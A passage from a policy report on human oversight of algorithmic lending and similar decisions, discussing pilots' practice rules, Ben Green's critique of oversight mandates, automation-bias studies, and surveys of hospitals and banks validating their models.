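Seven 8-hour shifts are 56 hours, about a tenth of a full-time quarter. At 20 minutes a file, an underwriter could judge 168 loan applications without the model in that time. The right amount for a reactor operator isn't necessarily right for an underwriter, but the comparison gives an idea of the time involved.

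US airline pilots have a simpler rule: they must have made at least three take-offs and three landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. This ensures some recent experience, but it does not set a minimum amount of time flying by hand. A pilot who flew manually for five minutes at each take-off and landing could meet the rule with half an hour of manual flying in three months.

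In 2013, after an increase in manual handling errors, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in their training and normal operations. When the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation audited the agency in 2016, the auditors found no procedure for making sure that pilots kept up their manual flying skills as well as learning to manage the automation. The agency was also poorly placed to determine how often they flew manually.

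The audit shows that even a regulator with a long history of setting practice rules, which had already identified the problem, could fail to measure the kind of practice it was worried about. It does not show that pilots had stopped practising. A bank regulator that required "regular manual underwriting" without defining it could easily fail to measure it too.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

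In a 2022 article, Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. These policies are based on the assumption that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong and overrule it. Green argues that the evidence does not support this.

Green's second objection is that oversight rules can make things worse. An agency that would hesitate to let a flawed algorithm decide alone may feel safe using it if a person oversees it. If that person cannot catch its errors, the public gets the flawed algorithm and a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, the agency or the software company can blame the employee who approved the decision.

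Green proposes requiring agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight would work. The public could then review the plan and reject it. A private lender has no obvious equivalent of public approval, but a bank supervisor could demand the same evidence.

Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is overseeing it.

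Some research supports Green's first objection. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions had not prevented it. This is a problem for the AI Act, which relies partly on making reviewers aware of the bias. In Tian Lu's field experiment, however, loan officers made better decisions when encouraged to question the AI's advice, so instructions may sometimes help.

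One reply to Green is that people can improve on an algorithm when they have information it lacks. Call workers in Allegheny County could hear the caller and look up the family's records, and they made many sound decisions despite faulty scores. Green's proposal could allow for such cases, because the county could offer these results as evidence. The two sides disagree mostly about who should have to prove what, and when.

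Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles that a person may have in an automated process, such as explaining a decision or taking responsibility for it. A loan officer who never corrects the scorecard may still help customers by explaining why they were refused. But this does not justify relying on the officer to catch errors, and Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify which role they intend the person to have.

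Removing human reviewers is not necessarily safer either, as Michigan's false fraud findings showed. Green does not recommend removing them, and would probably say that the state should never have adopted the system. But if an agency or firm already has a flawed system and will not give it up, even an unreliable reviewer may prevent some harm.

### Has anyone tested required oversight?

The AI Act's oversight rules have not started to apply, so no one can yet measure their effects. In the most relevant experiment, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. The professionals were equally likely to follow both, so their oversight did not prevent the discriminatory AI from affecting decisions.

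This is a hard test for a reviewer because discrimination is a pattern across many cases, and a recommendation to refuse one woman a loan may look reasonable by itself. Someone who saw the approval rates for men and women side by side would be much more likely to notice. The experiment therefore shows that case-by-case review is a poor way to catch discrimination, but reviewers might do better with errors that are visible in a single file, such as an income that does not match a bank statement.

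In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. Telling reviewers they have authority may not be enough if they do not know how their employer wants them to use it.

### Can banks and hospitals evaluate their own models?

Surveys suggest that many institutions use models they have not tested or do not fully understand. In a 2023 survey of US hospitals, analysed by Paige Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs*, 65 per cent used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44 per cent had checked for bias. About a quarter of all hospitals therefore used models without checking their accuracy locally.

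Local testing matters because a model that works well at one hospital may work badly at another with different patients. Most of the hospitals that used models got them from the company that supplied their electronic records, and some may have relied on that company's tests. The survey covered only what hospitals did, so we can't tell from it how many of the 25 had the staff to run a test but chose not to.

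In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46 per cent of British financial firms that used AI said they only partially understood the technology, and 34 per cent said they understood it completely. The regulators linked the partial understanding mainly to the use of models from outside suppliers. The survey covered many kinds of AI, so firms may understand their credit scorecards better than these figures suggest. Firms that claimed complete understanding may have been overconfident.

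SR 26-2 in the US and SS1/23 in the UK both call for banks to validate the models they buy. But the US guidance notes that a supplier may withhold the code, data or method, in which case the bank has to judge the model largely by its results. That makes staff who can recognise a bad result even more important.

### Which rules would catch lost expertise?

A rule requiring competent reviewers would probably not have revealed the problem at AccComp, the accounting firm whose staff had years of experience but had forgotten how to do part of their job. A rule requiring each accountant to prepare a few tax reports without the software, and someone else to check them, might have revealed it within months.

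Zillow's analysts lacked influence, so more practice would have made little difference. Article 26 is meant to address that weakness by requiring that overseers have authority. To enforce this requirement at a firm like naviHealth, a regulator would have to look at performance targets and disciplinary records, because a job description would show only the authority staff had in theory.

None of the banking or AI rules sets a minimum number of experts, so a lender could cut its underwriters from 50 to 5 without breaching a specific limit. US nuclear rules do set a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift. That minimum is useful only if the operators are competent, which is why the practice requirement and the annual test also matter.

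A similar rule for every lender would be expensive, and nobody knows how much practice underwriters need. Regulators could instead require a result, such as underwriters catching half of the errors planted in a test they take without the model, and let each lender decide how to achieve it. Someone outside the lender would probably have to run the test, since airports' own covert tests overstated their performance.
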